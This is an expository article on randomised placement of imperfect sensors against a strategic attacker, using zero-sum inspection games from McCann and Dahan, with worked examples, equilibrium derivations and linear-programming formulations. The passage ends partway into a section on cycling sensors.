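# Randomised placement of imperfect sensors against a strategic attacker

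## The monitoring game and how a placement is scored

Placing sensors against a strategic attacker is a problem in game theory and operations research. A defender must protect a network, such as a gas grid, a water system or a group of computers, but has fewer sensors than places to put them. The sensors sometimes miss an attack. The attacker chooses where to strike and may have studied the defender's routine for months. A fixed arrangement of sensors is then a poor defence, because an attacker who learns it can strike elsewhere. The standard remedy is to move the sensors at random, and the mathematical problem is choosing the probabilities.

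Security agencies use random schedules. Police at Los Angeles International Airport schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols with a system called ARMOR, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service assigns marshals to flights with one called IRIS (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*). The theory is older. In the hide-and-seek game that John von Neumann published in 1953, a hider picks one entry in a square table of numbers, and a seeker tries to pick a row or column that contains it. *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2024) compares this game to sensor placement: the rows and columns are the possible sensor locations, the entries are the targets, and a sensor watches every target in its row or column. Later versions of von Neumann's game gave both sides several resources and made detection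 imperfect. *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2022) then let the sensors differ in quality, and its game is a good basic model.

### Nodes, components and sensors

The network has a set of components, which the attacker can hit, and n nodes, where the defender can put sensors. A sensor at node v monitors a fixed group of components, called the monitoring set of v. On a gas network, the components might be pipes and the nodes junctions, where a pressure sensor registers a burst in any nearby pipe. On a computer network, the components might be the assets that a hacker is after, and the nodes machines that can run a detection program. Monitoring sets may overlap, so sensors at several nodes can monitor the same component.

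The defender has b1 sensors. Sensor k has accuracy λk, the probability that it detects an attack on any given component it watches, where 0 < λk ≤ 1. The sensors are numbered from most to least accurate, so λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … . A placement s assigns sensors to nodes and is written as a list, so s = (v4, v3) puts sensor 1 at node v4 and sensor 2 at node v3. The defender may leave a sensor unused but may not put two at the same node.

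The attacker has a budget of b2 attacks and can hit each component at most once, so an attack plan T is a set of at most b2 components.

McCann and Dahan treat the rule of one sensor per node as harmless, since a defender who wants two sensors at a node can add a copy of that node, with the same monitoring set, to the list. This works for the game in general, but the copies overlap completely, so it fails when the monitoring sets must be disjoint (have no component in common), the case in which the game has a simple solution. Their later paper, *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (2025), adopts the rule as a separate assumption, on the ground that it reduces interference between sensors.

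A second convention is that every component belongs to at least one monitoring set. This one is harmless, because if some components belonged to none, the attacker would always hit those first, and the game would concern only the remaining attacks.

The remaining assumptions have more substance:

- Detection is independent across sensors and across attacks. One sensor's miss does not make another sensor's miss more likely.
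- A detected attack does no damage, because the defender can respond in time. An attack succeeds if and only if every sensor watching its target misses it.
- The attacker can hit components but cannot damage the sensors.
- The two sides make their random choices independently of each other.

Bahamondes and Dahan's game has the same payoff, but the chance of detection depends on the node instead of the sensor. They also state that both sides know the network, the detection probabilities and what the opponent can do. Neither game accounts for false alarms or the cost of moving a sensor.

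### The expected number of undetected attacks

Take one placement s and one attack plan T. An attack on component e escapes only if all the sensors that watch e miss it. Sensor k misses with probability 1 − λk, and by independence the miss probabilities multiply. Adding up over the attacked components gives the expected number of undetected attacks:

u(s, T) = Σ over e in T of [ Π over sensors k watching e of (1 − λk) ]

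When no sensor watches e, the product is empty and equals 1, so the attack is certain to succeed. When sensors of accuracy 0.9 and 0.5 both watch e, the product is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Of the two kinds of independence, only the one between sensors affects the expected number of detections. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related, so if detecting one attack made detecting a second more likely, the average number of detections would stay the same and only the spread would change. But if two sensors watching the same component tended to fail together, the figure of 0.05 would be too low.

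Both players may randomise. A mixed strategy for the defender is a probability x(s) for every placement, and for the attacker a probability y(T) for every attack plan. The score of the pair is the average over both draws:

U(x, y) = Σ over s and T of x(s) · y(T) · u(s, T)

The defender tries to minimise U and the attacker tries to maximise it. The game is zero-sum because one side's loss is exactly the other's gain.

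McCann and Dahan illustrate the formula in their Example 1, which has five nodes and nine components. The monitoring sets are {e1, e2, e3} for v1, {e3, e6, e7} for v2, {e3, e4, e5} for v3, {e7, e8, e9} for v4 and {e8} for v5. The two sensors have λ1 = 0.9 and λ2 = 0.5. The defender uses the placement s = (v4, v3) with probability 0.4 and s′ = (v1, v2) with probability 0.6. The attacker uses the plan T = {e1, e3} with probability 0.2 and T′ = {e4} with probability 0.8.

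Under s, no sensor watches e1, and sensor 2 at v3 watches e3, so T yields 1 + 0.5 undetected attacks. Sensor 2 also watches e4, so T′ yields 0.5. Under s′, sensor 1 at v1 watches e1 and both sensors watch e3, so T yields 0.1 + 0.05. Neither the sensor at v1 nor the one at v2 watches e4, so T′ yields 1.

| Placement | Attack plan | Probability of the pair | Undetected attacks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
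| s | T | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.120 |
| s | T′ | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| s′ | T | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| s′ | T′ | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 1 | 0.480 |

The total is 0.778. McCann and Dahan print 0.698, and the difference comes from the two rows with T′. Their calculation has 1 undetected attack under s and 0.5 under s′, but the stated monitoring sets give 0.5 and 1. Their numbers fit an attack on e6, which only v2 monitors, and no other component fits them, so {e4} is probably a misprint for {e6}. The formula gives 0.778 for e4 and 0.698 for e6. A later posting of the same paper (McCann and Dahan, 2023) has the same apparent error, but nothing else in the analysis depends on it.

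### Why randomising helps

A much smaller game is enough to show what random placement achieves. Let there be two nodes, each watching one component of its own, one sensor of accuracy 0.8 and one attack. The expected number of undetected attacks is then:

| | Attack on component 1 | Attack on component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor at node 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sensor at node 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Suppose the defender always puts the sensor at node 1 and the attacker knows it. The attacker hits component 2 and is never detected, so the expected number of undetected attacks is 1. Even a perfect sensor would do no better. Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin each day to decide where to put the sensor. Whichever component the attacker picks, the sensor is there half the time, and the expected number of undetected attacks is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Randomising the placement therefore reduces the expected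 number by 40 per cent with the same equipment.

The largest possible gain from randomising depends on the game. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, found the limit for a related game in which one player sends goods through a network and the other removes a given number of links to stop them. When three links are removed, up to four times as much can get through against the best fixed choice of links as against the best random one. In general, the largest possible ratio is the number of removed links plus one, and the paper gives examples that reach it.

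The defender minimises the attacker's best chance of escaping detection by placing the sensor at each node with equal probability. If the defender places it at node 1 with probability q, an attack on component 1 escapes with probability 1 − 0.8q and an attack on component 2 with probability 0.2 + 0.8q. At q = 0.7 these are 0.44 and 0.76, so an attacker who knows q will attack component 2. The two probabilities both equal 0.6 at q = 0.5, and any other q raises one of them above 0.6.

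### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a choice that does as well as possible against the opponent's given strategy. The attacker can find one easily because the payoff is a sum over the attacked components. The attacker calculates the chance that an attack on each component would escape detection under the defender's random placement, then hits the b2 components with the highest chances. In McCann and Dahan's Example 1, the chance is 0.8 for e4 and e5, 0.7 for e6, 0.64 for e8 and e9, 0.46 for e1 and e2, 0.34 for e7 and 0.23 for e3. An attacker with two attacks does best by hitting e4 and e5, which gives 1.6 expected successes, about twice the 0.778 that the example's mixed strategy achieves.

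Because of the same additivity, an attack strategy affects U only through its marginal probabilities, which are the overall chances that the attacker hits each component. Bahamondes and Dahan show that U is the sum over components of the marginal probability of an attack times the probability that it escapes detection. In Example 1 the marginals are 0.8 for e4 and 0.2 each for e1 and e3, so U is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.778, which matches the table.

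When monitoring sets overlap, the defender has to compare whole placements, because the detection probabilities of two sensors on the same component cannot simply be added. Sensors with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 together detect an attack with probability 0.95, so it matters whether they are there on the same day or on different days. Against the attack strategy of Example 1, the best placement puts sensor 1 at v3, where it watches e4 and e3, and sensor 2 at v1, where it watches e1 and e3. This reduces the expected number of undetected attacks to 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.19.

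So neither strategy in Example 1 is a best response to the other. A pair of mixed strategies that are best responses to each other is called a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium. In the two-node game, both players tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium. When the defender tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 0.6 whichever target the attacker chooses. It is also 0.6 whichever placement the defender chooses when the attacker tosses a coin, so neither player can do better by changing strategy. The expected payoff in equilibrium, here 0.6, is the value of the game.

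An equilibrium might seem a fragile thing to plan around, since it appears to require a correct guess about the opponent. In zero-sum games it does not, and the reason is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. Consider first what happens without randomising. If the defender must fix a placement that the attacker then sees, the outcome in the two-node game is 1. If the attacker must fix a target that the defender then sees, it is 0.2. Moving second is worth 0.8 of an attack. The theorem states that once both players may use mixed strategies this gap closes completely:

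min over x of max over y of U(x, y) = max over y of min over x of U(x, y)

The left side is the smallest upper bound that the defender can guarantee on the number of undetected attacks, whatever the attacker does. The right side is the largest lower bound that the attacker can guarantee, whatever the defender does. Both equal the value of the game, which is therefore unique even when there are many equilibria. A defender who plays an equilibrium strategy does not need to predict what the attacker will do, because the upper bound holds against every attacker strategy.

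Any strategy, even a bad one, gives a bound on the value of the game. With two attacks, the placement strategy in Example 1 limits the damage to at most 1.6 and the attack strategy guarantees at least 0.19, so the value of that game lies between 0.19 and 1.6. These bounds also give a simple test for a proposed pair of strategies. If the damage from the attacker's best response to the placement strategy equals the damage from the defender's best response to the attack strategy, the pair is an equilibrium.

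### The linear program

The defender's side of the theorem translates directly into a linear program, that is, the minimisation of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities x(s) and the ceiling z:

minimise z

subject to Σ over s of x(s) · u(s, T) ≤ z for every attack plan T,

Σ over s of x(s) = 1, and x(s) ≥ 0 for every placement s.

The constraints cover only single attack plans, although the attacker may mix plans. This is enough because, as von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the payoff of a mixed reply is a weighted average of the payoffs of its plans, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An upper bound that holds for every single plan therefore also holds for any mixture.

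Each linear program has a partner called its dual, which here is the attacker's problem. The attacker chooses probabilities y(T) to maximise a floor w, subject to Σ over T of y(T) · u(s, T) ≥ w for every placement s. Both problems have feasible solutions, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming, and the minimax theorem follows. In practice, a solver that returns the optimal placement probabilities therefore also returns an optimal attack strategy and the value of the game.

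The two-node game can be solved by hand. If q is the probability of placing the sensor at node 1, the constraints are 1 − 0.8q ≤ z and 0.2 + 0.8q ≤ z. Weighting each constraint by one half and adding them eliminates q and leaves 0.6 ≤ z. No choice of q can therefore bring z below 0.6, and q = 0.5 attains that value. The weights are the attacker's equilibrium probabilities. An equilibrium attack strategy is in effect a proof that the defender can do no better, and anyone can check it without repeating the optimisation.

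### An attacker who knows the probabilities

So far the players have moved at the same time. A real attacker may well watch the site first and learn the defender's probabilities. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker observes it before responding.

The order of play makes no difference in the monitoring game, because an equilibrium placement strategy holds every attack plan to at most the value, even if the attacker knows the strategy. In the two-node game, the equilibrium strategy puts the sensor at each node half the time, and attacking either node yields 0.6 expected undetected attacks. Knowing the strategy helps the attacker only if the defender departs from equilibrium. At q = 0.7, an attacker who knows the strategy can expect 0.76 undetected attacks, 0.16 more than an uninformed attacker who picks a target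 by coin toss. The defender must still keep the day's draw secret, because an attacker who learned it could achieve 1 undetected attack, as against a fixed placement.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that a finite two-person zero-sum game has the same solutions whether the players move simultaneously or one commits to a strategy first. Equilibria are also interchangeable, so if the defender plays a strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker plays a strategy from another, the pair is still an equilibrium with the same payoff. The defender therefore does not need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

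All this depends on the game being zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which each player has two options. Option a gives the first player more than option b whatever the second player does, so in simultaneous play the first player chooses a, the second replies with c, and the first receives 1. If the first player can commit publicly to an even mixture of a and b, the second becomes indifferent between c and d. If the second player then chooses d, the first receives 2.5 on average. Commitment helps the first player here because the players' interests partly coincide. A security problem can also stop being zero-sum if the attacker cares about publicity or the cost of the attack as well as the number of successes, and Korzhyk and colleagues say that the deployed applications are not zero-sum.

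A defender with sensors can gain from knowing the attacker's target in advance. In the two-node game, a defender who knew the day's target would leave 0.2 undetected attacks on average instead of 0.6. A defender who knew only the attacker's equilibrium probabilities would still leave 0.6. Bertsimas and colleagues prove a stronger result for their network game, where a player who removes links at random does as well as one who knows in advance how the goods will travel. Their result relies on the sender being able to split the goods over many routes, so that a single fixed plan can hedge. An attack on a component cannot be split, so the attacker has to hedge by randomising.

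### The number of placements

In principle, the linear program can solve the game for any network, but its size is a problem because it has one variable for every placement and one constraint for every attack plan. With n nodes, the number of ways to place b1 different sensors, all of them in use, is n × (n − 1) × … × (n − b1 + 1). McCann and Dahan test their methods on a water distribution network from Kentucky with 420 nodes and 492 components. On this network, one sensor has 420 possible placements, two have 175,980, three have about 74 million, and five have about 1.3 × 10^13. For ten sensors, McCann and Dahan estimate about 1.54 × 10^26 variables.

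Their count is slightly low because, for placements that leave some sensors unused, it omits the choice of which ones to leave out. Including that choice gives about 1.57 × 10^26, but the difference has no practical importance. Using identical sensors, for which the order no longer matters, would not help much, because ten of them still have about 4 × 10^19 placements on this network.

The number of attack plans grows too, though from a smaller base. With one attack, the program for this network has only 494 constraints. Allowing two attacks adds about 121,000 plans, and allowing three adds almost 20 million more.

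Most of these variables can be zero, because a linear program of this form always has an optimal solution that gives positive probability to no more placements than there are attack plans. With one attack on the Kentucky network, the defender therefore needs at most 493 of the 10^26 placements. The computational task is to find them without listing the rest.

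## Finding the detection probabilities to aim for

The defender can avoid listing placements when each component has only one node that can watch it. McCann and Dahan give the example of a computer network divided into closed sections, each with one machine that can detect attacks on that section only. Customs inspection has the same structure. In their 2025 paper, McCann and Dahan study hiding places for smuggled goods, such as shipping containers, each with room for a limited number of items. A container with room for five items corresponds to a node with five components in its monitoring set.

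Because the monitoring sets in such networks are disjoint, the defender can first choose how likely detection should be at each node and then find a random placement that produces those probabilities. Finding the placement is easy because the defender only has to cycle the sensors over the nodes. Choosing the probabilities is harder, but the defender can calculate them exactly from little more than the sizes of the monitoring sets and a rough idea of the number of attacks.

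### From placements to detection probabilities

In the general game several sensors may watch the same component, so their chances of missing an attack multiply. With disjoint monitoring sets, at most one sensor watches any component, and the detection probability of a node is a plain sum:

d(v) = Σ over sensors k of λk × (probability that sensor k is at v)

If a sensor of accuracy 0.9 is at v half the time and a sensor of accuracy 0.5 is there a fifth of the time, then d(v) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55.

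Every component in the monitoring set of v has this same detection probability, so it makes no difference which of them the attacker hits. Only the number of attacks in each set matters. Let ai be the expected number of attacks in the monitoring set of node vi. The expected number of undetected attacks is then

U = Σ over nodes i of ai × (1 − d(vi))

The defender can randomise over any number of placements, and the attacker over any number of attack plans, but the payoff depends only on n detection probabilities and n expected numbers of attacks.

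Neither player can choose these numbers freely. Let mi be the number of components in the monitoring set of vi, with the nodes numbered so that m1 ≥ m2 ≥ … ≥ mn. The attacker can hit each component only once, so ai is at most mi. The ai must also sum to at most b2. The detection probabilities of any k nodes sum to at most λ1 + … + λk, the total when the k best sensors are always at those nodes.

### Why the attacker spreads the attacks

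Example 2 of McCann and Dahan has five nodes, whose monitoring sets contain 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 components. The defender has four sensors with accuracies 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the attacker can hit ten of the sixteen components.

Suppose the attacker attacks every component at v1 and v2 and one component at v3. A defender who expects this puts the three best sensors at those nodes, in that order, and detects 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.9 attacks on average, so only 3.1 succeed. Concentrating the attacks gives the best sensor more to detect. If the attacker instead makes three attacks at v1, two each at v2, v3 and v4, and one at v5, the defender's best reply detects only 4.9 on average.

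Ideally, the attacker would make two attacks at every node. The four sensors would then detect 2 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 4 attacks on average, wherever the defender placed them, and the other six would succeed. But v5's monitoring set has only one component, so the tenth attack has to go to a larger set, where the defender may have placed a better sensor. Small monitoring sets therefore help the defender, even if no sensor ever watches them, because they limit how evenly the attacker can spread the attacks.

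McCann and Dahan describe the best spread as filling layers. The attacker uses five attacks to hit one component at each node, and four more to hit a second component at v1, v2, v3 and v4. This leaves no more components to hit at v4 and v5. The last attack goes to v1, v2 or v3 with probability 1/3 each. The expected numbers of attacks are therefore 7/3 at each of the first three nodes, 2 at v4 and 1 at v5.

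The same pattern holds for other networks. The attacker raises the expected number of attacks at each node to a common level L. If a node's monitoring set is too small for L attacks, the attacker hits everything in the set. L satisfies min(m1, L) + … + min(mn, L) = b2.

### Computing k*

To find L, it is enough to know how many monitoring sets the attacker does not fill. McCann and Dahan call this number k*. For a trial value k, suppose that the attacker hits every component of the nodes after vk and divides the remaining attacks equally among the first k nodes. Each of those nodes then gets

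L(k) = (b2 − m(k+1) − … − mn) / k

attacks on average, where m(k+1) is the size of the next set in the order. This is a sensible spread only if L(k) is at least m(k+1). If it is smaller, node v(k+1) has more attacks than the nodes before it, and the attacker should move some of them. So k* is the smallest k from 1 to n for which

L(k) ≥ m(k+1), with m(n+1) defined as 0,

and the common level is L = L(k*). Some k always satisfies the condition, because at k = n it only requires that b2/n ≥ 0. For Example 2 the calculation is:

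| k | Attacks left for the first k nodes | L(k) | Size of the next set | L(k) ≥ next size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 11 = −1 | −1 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 1.5 | 4 | no |
| 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2.25 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | yes |

The negative entry at k = 1 means the other four nodes have eleven components, more than the attacker can hit. The smallest k that passes is 3, so k* = 3 and L = 7/3, which is consistent with the layers.

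The column for L(k) rises to a peak at k* and then falls, as it does in general. Going from k to k + 1 adds one node and m(k+1) attacks, so L(k+1) is a weighted average of L(k) and m(k+1). The average rises while the next set is larger than the current average. Once the next set is no larger, the average stops rising, and it cannot rise again because the later sets are smaller still. The algorithm in McCann and Dahan's 2025 paper uses this property and picks the k with the highest average. If two values of k tie, the 2025 algorithm takes the largest and the 2022 definition the smallest, but L is the same for both.

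k* is the number of sets that the attacker does not fill, except when b2 equals the total number of components. The attacker then hits every component and fills every set, but the formula gives k* = 1 rather than 0. The results below still hold in that case.

### The equilibrium probabilities

Theorem 1 of McCann and Dahan's 2022 paper states that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if it produces the following numbers. For the defender:

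- Nodes v1 to vk* all have the same detection probability, (λ1 + … + λk*) / k*. If there are fewer than k* sensors, the sum runs over all of them and the divisor is still k*.
- If the defender has more than k* sensors, the remaining ones go to fixed nodes in order, sensor k* + 1 to the next node after vk*, sensor k* + 2 to the one after that, and so on. The detection probability of such a node is the accuracy of its sensor.
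- Any nodes left over never have a sensor, so their detection probability is 0.

For the attacker, the expected number of attacks is L at each of the first k* nodes, and at every later node the attacker hits all the components. The value of the game is

b2 − Σ over i from 1 to b1 of λi × min(mi, L)

The sum is the expected number of detections. Sensor i contributes its accuracy times the expected number of attacks at node i. In practice, the first k* sensors change places among the first k* nodes, but this doesn't affect the total because those nodes all have the same expected number of attacks.

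In Example 2, the three best sensors move among v1, v2 and v3, so each of these locations has a detection probability of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. The sensor with accuracy 0.2 stays at v4, and v5 has no sensor.

| Node | Components | Detection probability | Expected attacks | Expected undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 5 | 0.6 | 7/3 | 0.933 |
| v2 | 4 | 0.6 | 7/3 | 0.933 |
| v3 | 4 | 0.6 | 7/3 | 0.933 |
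| v4 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| v5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | | 10 | 5.4 |

The value formula gives the same result: 10 − (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) × 7/3 − 0.2 × 2 = 10 − 4.2 − 0.4 = 5.4.

The defender leaves v5 open, even though the attacker is certain to hit it, because a sensor there could detect at most one attack, while the same sensor at v4 could detect two. Moving the weakest sensor from v4 to v5 would lose 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2 detections. The defender would put a fifth sensor at v5.

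The linear program for this small network covers 501 placements and 58,651 attack plans. The theorem replaces the program with a short table and a few sums.

### Checking that neither side can do better

The 2022 paper states the theorem without a proof. In the 2025 paper, McCann and Dahan prove a more general version by showing that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. The same method works here and can be done by hand in Example 2.

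Under the defender's strategy, an attack escapes detection with probability 1 at v5, 0.8 at v4 and 0.4 at the other three nodes. With ten attacks, the attacker does best to hit the one component at v5, the two at v4 and any seven of the thirteen others. The expected number of undetected attacks is then 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.4 = 5.4, and the defender's strategy guarantees that it is never higher.

Under the attacker's strategy, the expected numbers of attacks at v1 to v5 are 7/3, 7/3, 7/3, 2 and 1, and a sensor of accuracy λ at node vi detects λ × ai of them on average. The defender does best by putting the three most accurate sensors at the first three nodes, in any order, and the remaining one at v4. This detects 4.6 attacks on average and leaves 5.4 undetected, so the attacker's strategy guarantees at least 5.4 undetected attacks. The defender's strategy guarantees at most 5.4, so the two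 strategies form an equilibrium.

In general, the attacker looks for the components with the lowest detection probability. The first k* nodes all have the same detection probability, which is an average of the k* best accuracies, counting a missing sensor as 0. No later sensor is more accurate than any of these, so no later node has a higher detection probability than the first k*. The attacker therefore loses nothing by hitting every component of the later nodes, and has enough attacks to do so because L cannot be negative. The remaining attacks have to go to the first k* nodes, where every component is equally well protected, so it doesn't matter how the attacker divides them. The theorem's attack strategy follows this pattern, so it is a best response.

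For the defender, the proof compares pairs of sensors. Suppose a sensor of accuracy λ is at a node with a expected attacks, and a worse sensor of accuracy λ′ is at a node with a′ expected attacks, where a ≥ a′. Exchanging them changes the expected number of detections by

(λa′ + λ′a) − (λa + λ′a′) = −(λ − λ′)(a − a′)

which is never positive. The same calculation with λ′ = 0 covers moving a sensor to an empty node. No exchange can therefore improve on a placement that matches the best sensors to the most attacked nodes. The theorem's attack strategy puts L attacks at each of the first k* nodes and no more than L at any later one, with the numbers decreasing in order of set size. So the defender does best to keep the k* best sensors at the first k* nodes, in whatever order, and to put the others at the following nodes in turn. A strategy with the theorem's detection probabilities achieves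 this maximum.

The attacker must also be able to produce the required numbers. In Example 2 the attacker can do this with three plans, each used with probability 1/3. All three plans include the same nine components, two at each of the first four nodes and one at v5. One plan adds a third component at v1, another at v2 and the last at v3. The attacker can also produce the required numbers in other networks, because L never exceeds the size of any of the first k* monitoring sets. If it did, k* would not be the smallest k that passes the test.

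The theorem describes a class of equilibria, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose v4 and v5 had one component each and the attacker had nine attacks. The attacker would hit both nodes for certain, and the defender could leave the weakest sensor at v4 or alternate it between the two nodes. Either choice leaves 4.6 undetected attacks. The 2022 theorem uses the fixed position, while the method in the 2025 paper alternates the sensor.

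Example 2 has no such alternatives. The expected numbers of attacks at v4 (2) and v5 (1) differ from each other and from 7/3, so every best response keeps the weakest sensor at v4 and the other three at the first three nodes. If those three nodes had unequal detection probabilities, the attacker could aim most of the remaining seven attacks at the least protected one and do better than 5.4.

### The same sensors in fixed positions

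Suppose now that the defender in Example 2 never moves the sensors and the attacker knows where they are. The natural arrangement puts the best sensor at the largest set, the next best at the next largest, and so on. The attacker then hits the one component at v5, both at v4, all four at v3 and three of the four at v2. The expected number of undetected attacks is

1 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5

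The sensor with accuracy 0.9 detects nothing because the attacker avoids v1. Reducing the sensor's accuracy to 0.5 would not change the result.

No other fixed arrangement does better. The attacker targets ten of the sixteen components and will skip the six best protected. The best sensor watches at most five components, so the attacker can always avoid it. The best two watch at most nine between them, so at most three attacks face an accuracy of 0.5 or more. The best three watch at most thirteen, so at most seven attacks face 0.4 or more. All four watch at most fifteen, so at most nine attacks face any sensor. The expected number of detections is therefore at most 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.5, which leaves at least 6.5 of the ten attacks undetected.

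Random placement reduces this to 5.4, or by about 17 per cent. Not every way of randomising does as well:

| Defender's strategy | Detection probabilities at v1 to v5 | Undetected attacks against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed placement | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 6.5 |
| All sensors move over all five nodes equally | 0.4 at every node | 6.0 |
| All sensors move over v1 to v4 equally | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5.5 |
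| Equilibrium | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 5.4 |

Moving the sensors evenly around the whole network gives less than half of the possible improvement. Leaving v5 unprotected gives almost all the rest, and keeping the weakest sensor at v4 adds only 0.1.

A fixed placement hurts the defender only when the attacker knows it. Against the equilibrium attack strategy, it leaves 5.4 undetected attacks, the same as the random placement. An attacker who never varies the plan also loses by it, but less than the defender does. The best fixed attack plan is the even spread, with 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 attacks at the five nodes, and a defender who knows it can limit undetected attacks to 5.1.

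### How much the defender must know about the sensors

The formula for k* does not include the sensors' accuracies. The attacker's equilibrium strategy depends only on the sizes of the monitoring sets and the number of attacks, and the defender uses the accuracies only to rank the sensors. Halving the accuracy of every sensor in Example 2 would raise the expected number of undetected attacks from 5.4 to 7.7 but leave the best schedule unchanged.

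The defender does not need the full ranking, because the k* best sensors all move over the same k* nodes and their order among themselves does not matter. In Example 2, the defender only has to know which of the four sensors is the worst. A defender with k* sensors or fewer does not need to rank them at all. Ranking errors can matter only when there are more than k* sensors, and how much they matter then is a separate question.

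In the 2025 paper, McCann and Dahan prove that the same independence holds when the players are uncertain about each other's resources. They conclude that the defender gains no strategic advantage by keeping the accuracies secret. An attacker who learns them can predict the outcome better but has no reason to change strategy. This conclusion assumes that accuracy depends on the sensor. If accuracy depended on the node instead, an attacker who knew the accuracies would also know which nodes were hard to protect.

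### How much the defender must know about the attacks

The number of attacks, b2, affects the defender's strategy only through k*, so the defender may be able to choose a strategy without knowing b2 exactly. McCann and Dahan prove in Corollary 1 that the set of equilibrium placement strategies is the same for all values of b2 smaller than n times the size of the smallest monitoring set. For these values, the attacker has too few attacks to fill any set while spreading them evenly, so k* = n. Every sensor moves over every node, and all components have the same detection probability. The defender can therefore calculate as if there were only one attack.

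The value k* equals n exactly when k = n − 1 fails the test, which happens when (b2 − mn) / (n − 1) < mn, or equivalently b2 < n × mn. If all the monitoring sets have the same size, n × mn is the total number of components, so the defender needs no estimate of b2 unless the attacker can hit every component. If the sets differ in size, the range of b2 that meets this condition can be narrow. In Example 2 the smallest set has one component, so the corollary covers only one to four attacks.

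The same reasoning extends beyond the corollary, because the theorem's detection probabilities stay the same as long as k* does. The value of k* is at most k when b2 is at least k × m(k+1) + m(k+1) + … + mn, which is the number of attacks needed to fill every set up to the size of set k + 1. For the network and sensors of Example 2, this gives four ranges:

| Number of attacks | k* | Detection probabilities at v1 to v5 | Expected undetected attacks |
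|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5 | 0.4 at every node | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| 9 to 14 | 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 5.0 to 7.0 |
| 15 or 16 | 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 7.4 to 7.5 |

A defender who expects about 12 attacks can use the same schedule for any number from 9 to 14. At 5, 9 and 15 attacks, where a new range starts, the detection probabilities from the row above work equally well. With 15 or 16 attacks, the defender does not need to randomise, because the attacker hits nearly everything and cannot avoid the good sensors.

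Choosing the wrong range can hurt the defender in either direction. A defender who prepares for one attack and faces ten misses 6.0 attacks instead of 5.4. A defender who prepares for ten and faces one leaves v5 unprotected, so an attack there is certain to succeed. Moving the sensors over all five nodes would have reduced its probability of success to 0.6.

### Unused sensors and attacks held back

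In equilibrium the defender never leaves a sensor idle, provided there are no more sensors than nodes. This is Proposition 2 of McCann and Dahan's 2022 paper, and it follows from the attack strategy in Theorem 1, which gives every node a positive expected number of attacks. Whenever a sensor is idle, some node has no sensor, and placing the idle one there would raise the expected number of detections. A strategy that sometimes leaves a sensor idle is therefore not a best response to this attack strategy. Since equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, it cannot be part of any equilibrium. The argument assumes that using a sensor costs nothing.

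The attacker likewise uses all b2 attacks in every equilibrium, except possibly when the defender has at least k* perfect sensors. With fewer, every component has some chance of escaping detection under the defender's equilibrium strategy, so an additional attack always increases the expected number of successes. With k* perfect sensors, the first k* nodes have a detection probability of 1, so additional attacks there achieve nothing.

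If the three best sensors in Example 2 were perfect and the fourth still had accuracy 0.2, the value of the game would be 10 − 3 × 7/3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.6. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that the attacker could achieve this value with nine attacks, two at each of v1 to v4 and one at v5. In general, the plan in the proposition fills every set up to the size of set k* + 1, so it uses the smallest number of attacks in the range for that k*.

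Perfect sensors detect all six attacks at v1, v2 and v3, but the attacker needs these attacks as decoys to keep the sensors there. If the attacker made only the other three attacks, two at v4 and one at v5, the defender could move two of the perfect sensors to those nodes and detect all three. With two attacks at each of the first four nodes, the defender gains nothing by moving a perfect sensor to v4, because the node it leaves has just as many attacks.

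The number in the proposition is sufficient but not always the minimum. If the fourth sensor were perfect too, the value would be 1. The attacker could guarantee that value with five attacks, one at each node, because four sensors cannot cover all five nodes and one attack would always succeed.

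## Building the random schedule by cycling sensors

Equilibrium detection probabilities are averages over many days, but each day the defender must place every sensor at one node, with no two at the same node. In Example 2 the attacker leaves k* = 3 monitoring sets partly unattacked, and the three best sensors move among the nodes of those sets. Each should spend a third of its time at each of the three nodes. If each sensor's node were chosen independently and uniformly at random, the sensors would land on three different nodes with probability only 3!/3³ = 2/9. On all other days, at least two sensors would share a node and at least one node would have none.

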